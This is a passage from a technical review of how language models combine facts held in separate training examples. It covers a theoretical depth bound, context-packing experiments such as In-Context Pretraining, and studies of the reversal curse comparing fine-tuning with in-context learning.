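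In the sequential case, each factor is the sum of an ordinary part and a gradient part, and the gradient part is multiplied by η. A term with k gradient parts is therefore multiplied by ηᵏ. The table shows the result for two layers, which give nine factors, at η = 10⁻⁴, assuming all the other numbers are of size one.

| Gradient factors (k) | Ways to choose them | Ways × ηᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
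| 1 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 36 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 84 | 8.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

In a network this shallow, an approximation could drop nearly everything that involves S₁. In a deep network, the number of ways to choose the factors is large enough to partly offset the smallness of the powers of η. With 24 layers, the largest contributions come from terms with about 28 million gradient factors, or about one factor in 10,000.

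The ½ in the bound comes from how widely these large terms spread. Each term has about η·3ᴸ gradient factors, distributed over d entries. As with repeated coin tosses, the count at each entry varies by about the square root of its average, so the range of counts scales with √η. Over d entries, this multiplies the number of large terms by (√η)ᵈ, which subtracts ½ log₃(1/η)·d from the logarithm.

### Whether the deficit survives the constants

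The argument so far assumes that the small terms are negligible. The proof in the appendix has to guarantee this for any weights within fixed limits, which is difficult because a single term can contain many billions of weights multiplied together. If the weights in one term are only slightly larger than those in another, the difference compounds until it outweighs even a very high power of η. The proof therefore drops terms only under a condition so strict that, for networks of realistic size, it keeps them all.

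The table gives log₃ of the rank, divided by the width, for a network with 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 16 attention heads, trained at η = 10⁻⁴.

| Case | Bound | log₃(rank) / d |
|---|---|---|
| Shared input, exact rank | Lower bound, for almost all weights | about 8 |
| Shared input, exact rank | Upper bound | below 40 |
| Sequential | Upper bound from counting every term, whatever its size | about 37 |
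| Sequential | Upper bound from the theorem, including the factor (√η)ᵈ | about 79 |

The final bound in the appendix is roughly (4L + ½ log₃ η)·d, before corrections for the width. The learning rate subtracts 4.2 from the last row, but the steps needed to obtain that reduction add far more, so the result is weaker than the bound from counting every term and ignoring η. The same is true for every network that meets the theorem's conditions.

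The Õ notation cannot establish the difference either, because it ignores constant factors. The appendix requires 2(1+η)d/η to be less than 3ᴸ, which keeps ½ log₃(1/η) below L/2, so the bracket L + ½ log₃ η always lies between L/2 and L. The two upper bounds are therefore formally of the same order.

Levine and colleagues tried to show that the gap is meaningful by proving that some choice of weights reaches the in-context bound, even when small terms are ignored. In their construction, which illustrates what attention can do in principle, the network turns the markers into two vectors of length one and raises their dot product to the power 3ᴸ⁻². With 24 layers the power is about 31 billion, so the output is 1 if the vectors are identical and practically zero if they differ even slightly, as in the company-matching test but with an enormous number of companies.

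But the proof covers only a tiny tolerance ε. For the example network, ε is below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, whereas the smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound for the shared input at any precision a computer uses. It also gives no reason to think training would find these weights.

The deficit of four to six layers is therefore best treated as a heuristic. The count of large terms makes it plausible that sentences interact less through a gradient step than within a shared context window, and a sharper proof might confirm this for weights of ordinary size. Levine and colleagues describe the result as a gap between upper bounds and note that the sequential bound may be loose. If it is, the real deficit could be much larger than six layers, and they suggest it might even be a fixed fraction of the network's depth.

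### Conditions that differ from real training

Dropping the softmax and ReLU is a large simplification, but with them the network would not be a polynomial of fixed degree. To defend this, the 2020 paper by Levine and colleagues cites an experiment by Press and colleagues in which a Transformer applied all its attention layers before its feed-forward layers. It predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as the usual design, with a perplexity (a measure of error) of 18.82 against 18.63. The paper also cites work in which models without the softmax did about as well as models with it on most of a set of artificial tasks. This evidence concerns how a network combines words within one input, so it doesn't test whether the simplification is harmless when one sentence acts through the weights.

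Some of the theorem's other conditions exclude common cases. The square of the sentence length must be smaller than the width, which allows at most 71 tokens at Beam's width and 27 at a width of 768. At η = 10⁻⁴ and a width of 768, the network must have at least 16 layers, but the smallest GPT-3 model, which has that width, has only 12. Every weight and gradient must stay above some minimum size, but in a real network many gradients are close to zero.

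The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but nearly all language models are trained with Adam or a related optimiser, including those in Levine and colleagues' experiments. Adam rescales the gradient, so a typical weight moves by roughly η however small its gradient is. Suppose a weight is 0.02, its gradient is 0.001 and η is 10⁻⁴. Plain descent changes the weight by 0.0005 per cent, and Adam changes it by about 0.5 per cent. Replacing η with these relative changes in the deficit formula gives a deficit of 5.6 layers with plain descent and 2.4 with Adam. The theorem doesn't cover this use of the formula, but the calculation shows that the learning rate alone doesn't determine how strong a trace the sentence leaves.

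Batching, by contrast, would increase the deficit. In the theorem, the update comes from S₁ alone. In a batch of 50 million tokens like Beam's, a ten-token sentence supplies about one five-millionth of the averaged gradient, which would add 7 layers. Momentum, the part of Adam that averages recent gradients, also delays the effect. At the setting Levine and colleagues used, a new gradient contributes a tenth of its weight to the average at its own step and less at each later one.

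Assuming that training on S₂ comes immediately after S₁ favours the sequential case, as they point out, because in practice thousands of other updates may come between the two. A bound that holds in this setting should also hold in less favourable ones. That reasoning works for a sentence the model sees once, but important facts appear many times in a large corpus, and if their gradients point the same way, the changes accumulate. By the same formula, 100 repetitions at η = 10⁻⁴ would halve the deficit to 2.1 layers, and 10,000 would remove it. The formula becomes unreliable well before 10,000 repetitions, since the error signal shrinks as the model learns the fact, but a deficit based on a single step is probably too high for well-known facts.

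The theorem also assumes the ordinary next-token loss, under which two examples in a batch have no effect on each other. Other objectives compare examples directly. *Structure Inducing Pre-Training* (McDermott, Yap and colleagues, 2021) adds a second loss term that moves the vectors of whole training examples close together if the examples are linked in a user-supplied graph. With such a term, a staff page and a company page could influence each other's gradients within one step, even though attention never connects them.

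The theorem covers an easier case than the two-hop question, because in the sequential representation S₂ is still in the input and only S₁ has to come from the weights. When a user asks "In which city is Ilse Brandt's employer based?" with neither sentence in the prompt, both have to come from the weights. After one training step on each sentence, any part of the output that combines the two has a factor of η² or a higher power of η, and η² is only 10⁻⁸ at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

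### The comparison with T5

As evidence from real models, Levine and colleagues cite T5, a family of Transformers from Google. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) fine-tuned T5 to answer factual questions with no documents in the input. The largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, did about as well as several smaller systems that could look up relevant documents. Levine and colleagues note that this model has 48 layers, while the smaller systems have 12 to 24. They take this as a sign that a deeper network can make up for having the information only in its weights, and that the extra depth needed may be well over six layers.

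The scores are broadly as described. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the best T5 model answered 35.2 per cent correctly. Earlier systems with access to documents scored between 28.1 and 33.3 per cent, and the best one at the time scored 41.5. On WebQuestions, T5 scored 42.8 per cent, slightly ahead of the best system with documents at 42.4. But those systems also had to find the right documents. On a version of Natural Questions where competing systems received the correct article, T5 found 36.2 per cent of the answers and the best competitor found 51.9 per cent.

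The results don't isolate the effect of depth. T5's 770-million, 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions all have 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers, but their scores on Natural Questions rose from 28.5 to 30.4 and then 32.6 per cent, so this improvement came from larger layers. Further pretraining on sentences with the names and dates blanked out raised the largest model's score by another 2.2 points.

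Some of T5's success also came from questions it had met during fine-tuning. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions from Natural Questions and found that about a third were near-copies of questions in the fine-tuning data. They then scored several systems separately on questions with and without such overlap. T5 and two of the three systems that read documents had results on both question sets:

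| System | Natural Questions: near-copy in the fine-tuning data | Natural Questions: answer absent from the fine-tuning data | WebQuestions: answer absent from the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters, no documents | 77.2% | 9.4% | 22.0% |
| DPR, with documents | 69.4% | 19.3% | 22.2% |
| RAG, with documents | 70.7% | 24.8% | 21.1% |

T5 did best on the near-copies, but there the question and its answer had appeared together in one training example, so this success is not evidence that a model can use information across examples. When the answer did not occur in the fine-tuning data, T5 had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. It then scored less than half as high as either system with documents on Natural Questions, but about the same as them on WebQuestions. The claim that a large model can match a smaller one that reads documents therefore holds here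 only for WebQuestions.

Neither set was designed to test whether a model can combine two facts. Roberts and colleagues state that they do not directly address multi-hop questions. Their results show that T5 can retrieve single facts from its weights, which is a weaker ability than the one the theorem is about.

### What the bound still allows

The theorem sets a very high upper bound on how strongly a network can relate sentences from separate training examples, so it does not prove that a network cannot relate them at all. Even if the deficit is taken at face value, the theorem still allows a log₃ rank of about 20,000 for a network with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. A function that matches the company in one sentence against a million possible companies in another has a rank of one million, or a log₃ rank of about 12.6.

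The comparison is only approximate, because the theorem counts rank in terms of the markers and leaves out constant factors. Still, the difference is so large that limited capacity of this kind is very unlikely to explain a model's failure to connect Ilse Brandt with Tromsø. More likely, training did not store the two facts in compatible forms, or the model doesn't look up the second fact after finding the first. Bounds on what a network could compute give no information about either possibility, so experiments are needed to investigate them.

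## Experiments that change only which texts share a training example

To test directly whether grouping matters, one can train two models on the same texts and change only which texts share a training example. One model would be trained on Ilse Brandt's staff page and the register entry for Norvik Glass in the same example, and the other would be trained on them in separate examples. Both would then get the same question. Several studies come close to this design, but most also change something else, such as how often a text recurs or how long training lasts.

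### Same batch or same example

Levine and colleagues followed their theorem with two experiments. The first used RoBERTa, a Transformer that learns by filling in masked words. They continued its training on sentences from a set of similarity tests, in which a model judges how close two sentences are in meaning. They also searched 100 million Wikipedia sentences for close neighbours of each test-set sentence and added these to the training data, arranging the same sentences in four different ways. The table gives the average score over seven tests, where a higher score means closer agreement with human ratings.

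| Arrangement | Related Wikipedia sentences | Random ones from the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| In the same training example | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| In the same batch, as separate examples | 58.8 | 58.4 |

Training without any Wikipedia sentences gave 59.8, and the model scored 53.5 before this extra training.

Related and random companions gave similar scores within a batch, as one would expect of separate examples. Moving related sentences from the batch into the example added 2.2 points, but moving random sentences added 1.6, which leaves only about 0.6 points for the sentences being related. Levine and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs, so this difference could be noise. They suggest that random sentences helped more inside the example because, in the batch, examples made only of Wikipedia text diluted the training on the test sentences. That would also explain why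 both batch arrangements did worse than adding nothing.

In the second experiment, they trained 345-million-parameter models of GPT-2's design on Wikipedia for 200,000 steps. For 20,000 further steps, half of each batch consisted of examples that grouped similar sentences from different articles. They then asked the models 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, with no documents in the prompt. Three models with only ordinary training each answered fewer than 50 correctly (under 0.25 per cent), and the model trained on grouped sentences answered about 250 (about 1.25 per cent). On three language-understanding tests, all the models were only slightly better than guessing.

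The grouping also changed how often the model trained on each sentence, because a sentence that resembles many others appears in many groups. The second experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of putting sentences in the same training example.

### Reordering a pretraining corpus

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Pretraining*, avoided this repetition at a much larger scale, with 306 billion tokens of web text and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They turned each of 235 million documents into a vector and linked it to its ten nearest neighbours. A greedy algorithm then followed the links, visiting each document once. It always moved to the most similar unused neighbour and jumped elsewhere when none remained. They cut the resulting sequence into windows of 8,192 tokens, which gave training examples made of related documents. The two baselines were random order and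 a simpler method that placed each document with its nearest neighbours and allowed repeats, much as Levine and colleagues had done with sentences.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 150 billion tokens with models of 1.3 billion parameters. They found related documents by their shared words and also trained a model with a mask that blocked attention between documents.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies. The results from Zhao and colleagues are for 8,192-token windows. The models answered Natural Questions without documents, so they had to rely on facts stored in their weights. Each HotpotQA question requires information from more than one Wikipedia article, and these articles were in the prompt.

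| Study | Training examples | Natural Questions, from memory | HotpotQA, articles in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Random documents | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| Shi and colleagues | Related documents, each used once | 17.0 | 21.9 |
| Shi and colleagues | Nearest neighbours, with repeats | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Random documents | 5.1 | 10.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Related documents | 5.4 | 14.5 |
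| Zhao and colleagues | Attention blocked between documents | 6.9 | 12.6 |

In both studies, grouping related documents made the models clearly better at combining articles in the prompt, but improved their recall from memory little or not at all. On TriviaQA, a second set of factual questions, reordering lowered Shi and colleagues' score from 49.3 to 48.0 per cent when the model answered from memory, but raised it from 48.1 to 51.6 per cent when the prompt included retrieved documents. The models also followed the prompt more often when it contradicted what they had learned in training, with the score on one such test rising from 39.6 to 45.8.

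Shi and colleagues suggest that their model memorises less. One reason may be that a gradient step stores little about a token that the model already predicts well. If an earlier document in the window gives Norvik Glass's location as Tromsø, the model can copy the city from there. With near-duplicate documents, it can copy even whole passages. When Shi and colleagues left near-duplicates in, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 7.3 to 8.3, about the same as with random ordering (8.2).

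Blocking attention between documents gave the best memory in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which they attribute to reduced distraction. They gave their models two unrelated documents in a row and measured how much attention went to the first while the model processed the second. In models trained without this blocking, about half the attention still went to the first document after 256 tokens of the second, even though a marker separated them. Attention to unrelated text adds noise to every prediction and to the resulting gradient.

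These results count against the idea that training on two texts in the same context window helps a model remember the connection between them. But neither study tested this directly, since most questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA require only a single fact. A model could show no gain on these benchmarks and still get better at combining two facts from memory.

### Packing the articles that a question needs

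To test two-hop questions, Prato and colleagues took three already trained models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and versions of Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion. They trained them further on the Wikipedia articles behind the easy part of HotpotQA and a tenth of 2WikiMultiHopQA. Questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA can require four articles. For example, deciding which of two films has the younger director requires an article on each film and one on each director.

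Both benchmarks list several articles for each question, some relevant and others only on a similar topic. To pack articles in pairs, Prato and colleagues randomly split each list into pairs and made each pair one training example, with attention allowed between the two articles. They drew new pairs in every epoch (pass through the data). If a list has ten articles and two are relevant, those two have a one in nine chance of sharing an example in any given epoch, and about a 69 per cent chance of sharing one at least once in ten epochs.

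After this training, they fine-tuned each model on question-and-answer pairs. The model received only the question and had to write out the titles and text of the relevant articles from memory, then its answer. Another language model judged whether the answer was correct. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. False recall is the share of correctly named articles whose text the model got wrong.

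| Articles per training example | HotpotQA: correct answers | HotpotQA: false recall | 2WikiMultiHopQA: correct answers | 2WikiMultiHopQA: false recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | 31.2% | 62.3% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 14.2% | 76.4% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 66.9% | 21.4% | 78.5% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 67.5% | 24.9% | 79.2% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 66.2% | 28.4% | 77.5% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 62.6% | 44.5% | 77.3% | 8.5% |
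| 2 or 4, at random | 68.6% | 18.3% | 76.6% | 5.5% |

These gains are far larger than those in the earlier experiments. About four to six articles worked best. Mixing pairs and groups of four gave the highest HotpotQA score, but mixing didn't consistently help across models and datasets, so its one-point lead probably means little.

With larger groups, the models more often wrote the wrong text under the right title. On HotpotQA with ten articles per example, this false recall reached 44.5 per cent in this model and 47.4 per cent in Gemma, both well above the levels without packing. Gemma's accuracy also fell slightly, from 58.6 per cent without packing to 57.7 per cent. Prato and colleagues suspect that the memories of articles in one example become entangled. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, false recall rose much less and stayed below the unpacked level.

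The 8-billion-parameter Llama, tested only with pairs, improved from 64.3 to 72.3 per cent on HotpotQA and from 66.5 to 77.8 on the other set. But it recalled the articles less accurately than the smaller models did, with or without packing, possibly because its learning rate was about 20 times lower than the 3-billion model's. So its results don't show whether packing would still help a large model that had learned the articles well.

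The models also received different amounts of training. Each trained until its loss stopped improving, which took longer with larger groups. At the standard batch size, Gemma processed 1.6 million articles without packing, 1.9 million in pairs, 2.8 million in fours and 5.5 million in eights, counting repeats. Open attention across longer examples also adds computation for each article. The gain from packing in eights could partly come from repeating every article more than three times as often. Packing in pairs increased the number of articles processed by only about a fifth, which is less likely to explain a gain of five to fourteen points.

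### What the gain depends on

Prato and colleagues then varied the procedure for Gemma, first testing whether packing helps only because each step covers more articles. They kept 256 articles in each step and changed how many shared a training example. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 59.1 per cent with one article per example, 65.7 with two, 65.1 with four and 62.1 with eight. Without packing, an eightfold increase in batch size changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points. This comparison is cleaner than Levine and colleagues', and it also favours sharing an example over sharing a batch.

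At a batch size of 64, most of the gain from packing came from letting the articles attend to each other. Accuracy was 60.1 per cent without packing, 60.3 with pairs that could not attend to each other, and 65.7 with pairs that could. At a batch size of 32, the figures were 58.6, 61.2 and 63.7, so about half of the gain remained with attention blocked. Blocking attention also removed most of the extra training that packing had required.

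The pairs also had to change. The table gives results for Gemma on HotpotQA at a batch size of 32.

| Training examples | Correct answers | False recall |
|---|---|---|
| Single articles | 58.6% | 15.5% |
| New pairs every epoch | 63.7% | 11.1% |
| Same pairs, order reshuffled every epoch | 61.2% | 14.9% |
| Same pairs, same order | 57.0% | 32.9% |

When the pairs and their order stayed fixed, packing was worse than no packing, and false recall doubled. Copying may explain this too. If the register entry for Norvik Glass always follows the same staff page, the model can learn to use that page to predict the entry, which doesn't help when it later has to write the entry without the page in its context. Changing which articles are packed together forces the model to predict each article in many contexts, so it has to rely more on the article itself.

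This may also help reconcile the gain with the pretraining results. Shi and colleagues used each document once, in a fixed context, and found no improvement in memory, whereas Prato and colleagues repeated each article with changing partners. But the studies also differ in other ways, including the fine-tuning on two-hop questions and the use of lists from a benchmark.

### Storage, recall or use of context

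Prato and colleagues' experiment shows that grouping affects the final answers even when the articles are the same, but it does not show which step improved. It also does not show that packing helps with latent reasoning, because the models wrote out the articles before answering, and models that had to answer without writing them out did consistently worse.

Better storage is one possible explanation, supported by the drop in false recall with pairs, but it can't be the whole explanation. With eight articles per example, Gemma's false recall on HotpotQA rose from 15.5 to 27.7 per cent, yet its share of correct answers rose from 58.6 to 62.1 per cent, and the share of recalled titles that were relevant rose from 65.6 to 69.7 per cent. The measure of false recall is also strict. In one published example, Gemma gave a television episode the wrong number and recalled the wrong article about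 the series, but still correctly named the comics publisher behind it.

Packing also seems to help a model choose which articles to recall, possibly because the answer format resembles the packed examples, in which one article follows another on a related topic. Unlike a model trained on single articles, a model trained on pairs has been trained to continue from a staff page to a company's entry. This would help with written recall but might not help with an immediate answer.

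A third possibility is that packing improved the use of context. Shi and colleagues' HotpotQA scores doubled when the articles were in the prompt, and a model that has just written out two articles has similar text in its context. Prato and colleagues could have separated this effect from memory by giving their packed and unpacked models the correct articles and comparing the answers. It would also help to know whether accuracy was higher for questions whose relevant articles had shared a training example. If it was not, the benefit would come from a general skill rather than from a stored link between the two articles.

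They formed the groups from all the benchmark's lists, which is another reason for caution. If these included the lists for the evaluation questions, the grouping itself gave the models information about which articles belonged together. An ordinary pretraining corpus has no such lists. Gemma and Llama had also almost certainly trained on Wikipedia before, so the articles were not new to them.

### When open attention helps

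Work from late 2025 and 2026 suggests that letting a model attend across documents helps when the documents are related and is useless or harmful when they are not. *LLaDA2.0* (2025), which studies language models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, reports consistently better results from blocking attention between unrelated documents. However, *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) notes that the developers of Llama 3 found such blocking had "limited impact" in ordinary pretraining, though it mattered for very long sequences, and that DeepSeek-V3 did not use it.

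Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, repeated over many epochs. With ordinary web documents, blocking attention between documents gave lower loss than allowing it. With more closely related documents, such as groups of news articles, allowing attention between them was much better, but only when the models trained on the text repeatedly.

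They had trouble at first reproducing the benefits of In-Context Pretraining. Their corpus had 200 million tokens instead of 300 billion, so most documents had no closely related document to be grouped with. To check whether this was the reason, they ordered a larger sample of about 20 billion tokens by similarity and took 200 million tokens from that ordering. The benefit returned, and it grew as the documents became more closely related. A null result in a small corpus may therefore only mean that the corpus contained few related documents.

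Kim and colleagues then created related texts by having Llama 3.1 rephrase each document up to 32 times. Shuffling these versions into the training data helped as much as having 1.48 times the original text. Grouping all versions of a document together, with the original last, helped as much as having 1.64 times the original text. Both conditions used the same texts, but part of the difference came from training length, because the model could be trained for more passes on the grouped versions before it began to overfit. When grouping used the training settings that suited shuffling, it still helped, but its advantage no longer grew with the number of rephrasings.

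The grouped training also improved predictions on documents of at most 621 tokens, so its benefit is not limited to using long contexts. Kim and colleagues found this benefit even though they kept the same windows in every epoch, which hurt recall in Prato and colleagues' tests. The two results need not conflict, because Kim and colleagues measured how well models predicted new text, while Prato and colleagues measured how well models reproduced the training articles.

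How the two texts are related also matters. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) compares training on exact repetitions with training on paraphrases, and measures how much more a model gains from a text's true source than from a neutral passage. With both texts in one window, this advantage was positive for paraphrases in two training runs (0.71 and 0.82) and negative for exact repetitions (−0.68 and −1.01).

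Training on one text can also help a model with another text outside the same window. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), the training data contained text in several representations, and learning from one improved performance on another. Blocking attention between the packed samples improved the results further, so the transfer must have come mainly through the shared weights. Such transfer only requires the representations to share patterns, which is easier than answering a two-hop question.

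## The same facts given in the prompt or by fine-tuning

The grouping experiments changed what surrounded a text during training. A more direct comparison is to give a model the same facts either by fine-tuning or in the prompt, and then ask for them in a different form. The simplest change is to reverse the fact. A person who has read "Norvik Glass is based in Tromsø" can say where the company is and also name a company in Tromsø.

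### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuned language models could do only the first of these. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about celebrities that GPT-4 had invented, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 people the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. The last 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. With 30 paraphrases for each order, this made 3,600 short documents.

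The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to questions in new wordings.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 per cent is partly a matter of scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

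After training with the name before the description, the models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data. Berglund and colleagues tested 12 fine-tuned models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and found no significant difference in any of them. Training the smallest model on 40,000 documents did not change this result. This is stronger evidence of a missing link than a wrong answer would be, since even a weak link between description and name should have shifted the probabilities, but it doesn't prove that the weights lack the link.

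When the prompt contained the fact and three worked examples, every GPT-3 model reversed it at least 96 per cent of the time.

The difference arises because a sentence in the prompt stays available in full, so attention can find it from either end. By contrast, training on a sentence directly rewards predicting its end from its beginning but not the reverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out.

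Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts that GPT-4 had learned in pretraining. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it gave a name 79 per cent of the time. Given one of those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. The second figure covers only the pairs that GPT-4 had supplied. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid identifying private individuals, but refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order GPT-4's training text gave these facts.

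The reversal curse does not explain failures on the Norvik Glass question, because "In which city is Ilse Brandt's employer based?" goes from person to company to city, the same direction as both training sentences. The question "Who works for a company in Tromsø?" does require reversing both.

### When models do reverse a fact

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the same invented celebrities, but also tested them with four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range of scores across the models. The score for open questions measures how much of the correct wording the answer contains, and guessing would score 25 per cent on multiple choice.

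| Order in training | Question | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Give the description | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | Give the name | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | Give the description | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |
| Description first | Give the name | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

When the facts gave the name before the description, models that almost never produced the right name on their own could usually pick it from a list. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models link the name and the description to the same person but are weak at recalling the name from the description. However, the list also makes this unnecessary, because the model can recall the description for each name and compare it with the question.

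The last row is odder, because models that could give the name without options did no better than chance when choosing from four names. When Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down the relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 70 to 100 per cent of cases. Models fail to recall the description from the name for people whose description came first in training. In one example, a model stated that the wrong man had composed a symphony and then chose him. Training for 20 epochs instead of 3 did not help, and adding multiple-choice questions with answers to the training data helped only for the people in those questions.

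Other exceptions come from changing the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines why such changes work. One method it tests suits ordinary left-to-right models. It puts a copy of the sentence with a word blanked out before the full sentence, as in "___ is based in Tromsø. Norvik Glass is based in Tromsø", and trains the model only on the full sentence. The model therefore has to predict the company after seeing the city. The test facts appeared only forwards in the training data, though many other facts appeared in both orders.

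This raised the reversal accuracy of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from near zero to 45.0 per cent on the invented celebrities and 16.7 per cent on sentences about nonsense words. A small model trained from scratch on a simpler dataset reached 99.5 per cent. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never blanked out the entity that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets. So the method works by training the reverse direction, not by teaching the model that facts can be reversed.

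The models' internal vectors fit this reading. The vector for a fact was far from the vector for its reverse, and a linear classifier could not reliably distinguish the offset between them from the offset to some other fact's vector. The fact and its reverse seemed to be stored separately, although a linear classifier could have missed a more complicated link between them.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that fits this account least well. They added an "identity bridge" to the forward facts, made of sentences with no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A 1-billion-parameter model then reversed 50 per cent of real-world relations, compared with almost none before.

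They explain this with a one-layer Transformer. A two-by-two example gives the idea. Let each number be the weight that links something in the question (column) to a possible answer (row):

| | "Norvik Glass" in the question | "Tromsø" in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Norvik Glass" | 1 | x |
| Answer "Tromsø" | 1 | 1 |

The forward fact sets the lower-left entry to 1, and the identity sentences set the two diagonal entries to 1. The remaining entry, x, represents the reversal, which no training sentence covers. In this kind of layer, gradient descent tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The norm is √5, or about 2.24, when x = 0 and exactly 2 when x = 1, so the layer should learn the reversal. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal entries can be zero. The norm is then 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so x stays at zero.

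The proof also assumes that the vectors for a relation and its inverse are exact opposites, so the model must already represent "employs" as the reverse of "works for". Even so, the 50 per cent result shows that a model can sometimes reverse facts given in only one direction, without seeing any reversed text.

### A controlled comparison with invented facts

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, extended the comparison beyond reversal. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and mostly invented words, so that pretraining could not have supplied the answers. They either fine-tuned the model on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, then asked the same questions. They scored the model by which candidate answer it assigned the highest probability. The prompt did not list the candidates,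 so the model could not work forwards from a list of options, as Lin's models could.

Most of the results are in charts without exact figures, so the table describes them in words.

| Dataset | Test | After fine-tuning | With the data in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues | Choose the name for a description | Near 0% | Near 100% |
| 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in 10 examples | Are glon less or more dangerous than femp? | Weaker | Noticeably better |
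| 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon" | Choose the conclusion from six statements | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
| Hierarchy of 110 categories in 2,200 short articles | Reversals and syllogisms | Above chance | Clearly better |
| The same hierarchy | Categories known only by their parent category | Poor | Hardly better |

The near-zero score on celebrities is worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four names. The training data included other celebrities in both orders, so the model was trained to produce some names but not others, and it always chose names from the first group. The score therefore reflects this bias towards certain names as well as a failure to learn the link.

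The hierarchy copies the structure of real animals and objects but replaces the words with made-up ones. "Gruds" stands for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded. A model given "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" should conclude that gruds are rony. The wrong answers are properties of other things in the dataset, so a model can't succeed just by recognising which words generally go together.

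Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the training text helped. If the text has "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings", the model can associate eagles with birds through wings, although this isn't a valid deduction. The reversal curse appears in its pure form only when the training text has no related facts to help, as with the invented celebrities.

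Having the data in the prompt was not always enough, either. For the held-out categories, the training text contained one fact, such as that gruds are abmes, and the model had to infer everything else from it. It did little better with that text in the prompt. This task offers fewer associations to use than the ordinary syllogisms, so association may also explain part of the model's success on those.

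Performance dropped as the prompt grew, so for the largest datasets Lampinen and colleagues included only an eighth of the documents, chosen at random. That may have removed facts that some questions needed. If so, the comparison understates how well the model can use facts in the prompt. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also sharply reduced accuracy when the data was in the prompt. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse from the prompt than after fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. The advantage of context thus depends on the model's ability to search a long and unfamiliar text.

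A preliminary experiment with an invented procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions showed a similar pattern. When there were few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew, while performance with the prompt hardly changed.

Each syllogism document contained both premises, but fine-tuning still did much worse than putting the same facts in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues split documents with several sentences into separate training examples by default, and they do not make clear whether they did so here. If the premises did share a training example, the result might mean that putting two facts together in training does not teach a model their conclusion.

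They tested how splitting affects the hierarchy. Splitting documents that contained several versions of each fact improved fine-tuning, but splitting the original articles sometimes made it worse. One figure caption states the reverse, but in the main comparison they left the original articles whole because splitting hurt fine-tuning. Their explanation for the improvement is that a model learns less from a fact already given in its context, which resembles the account of copying in packed documents.

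### Training on written-out inferences

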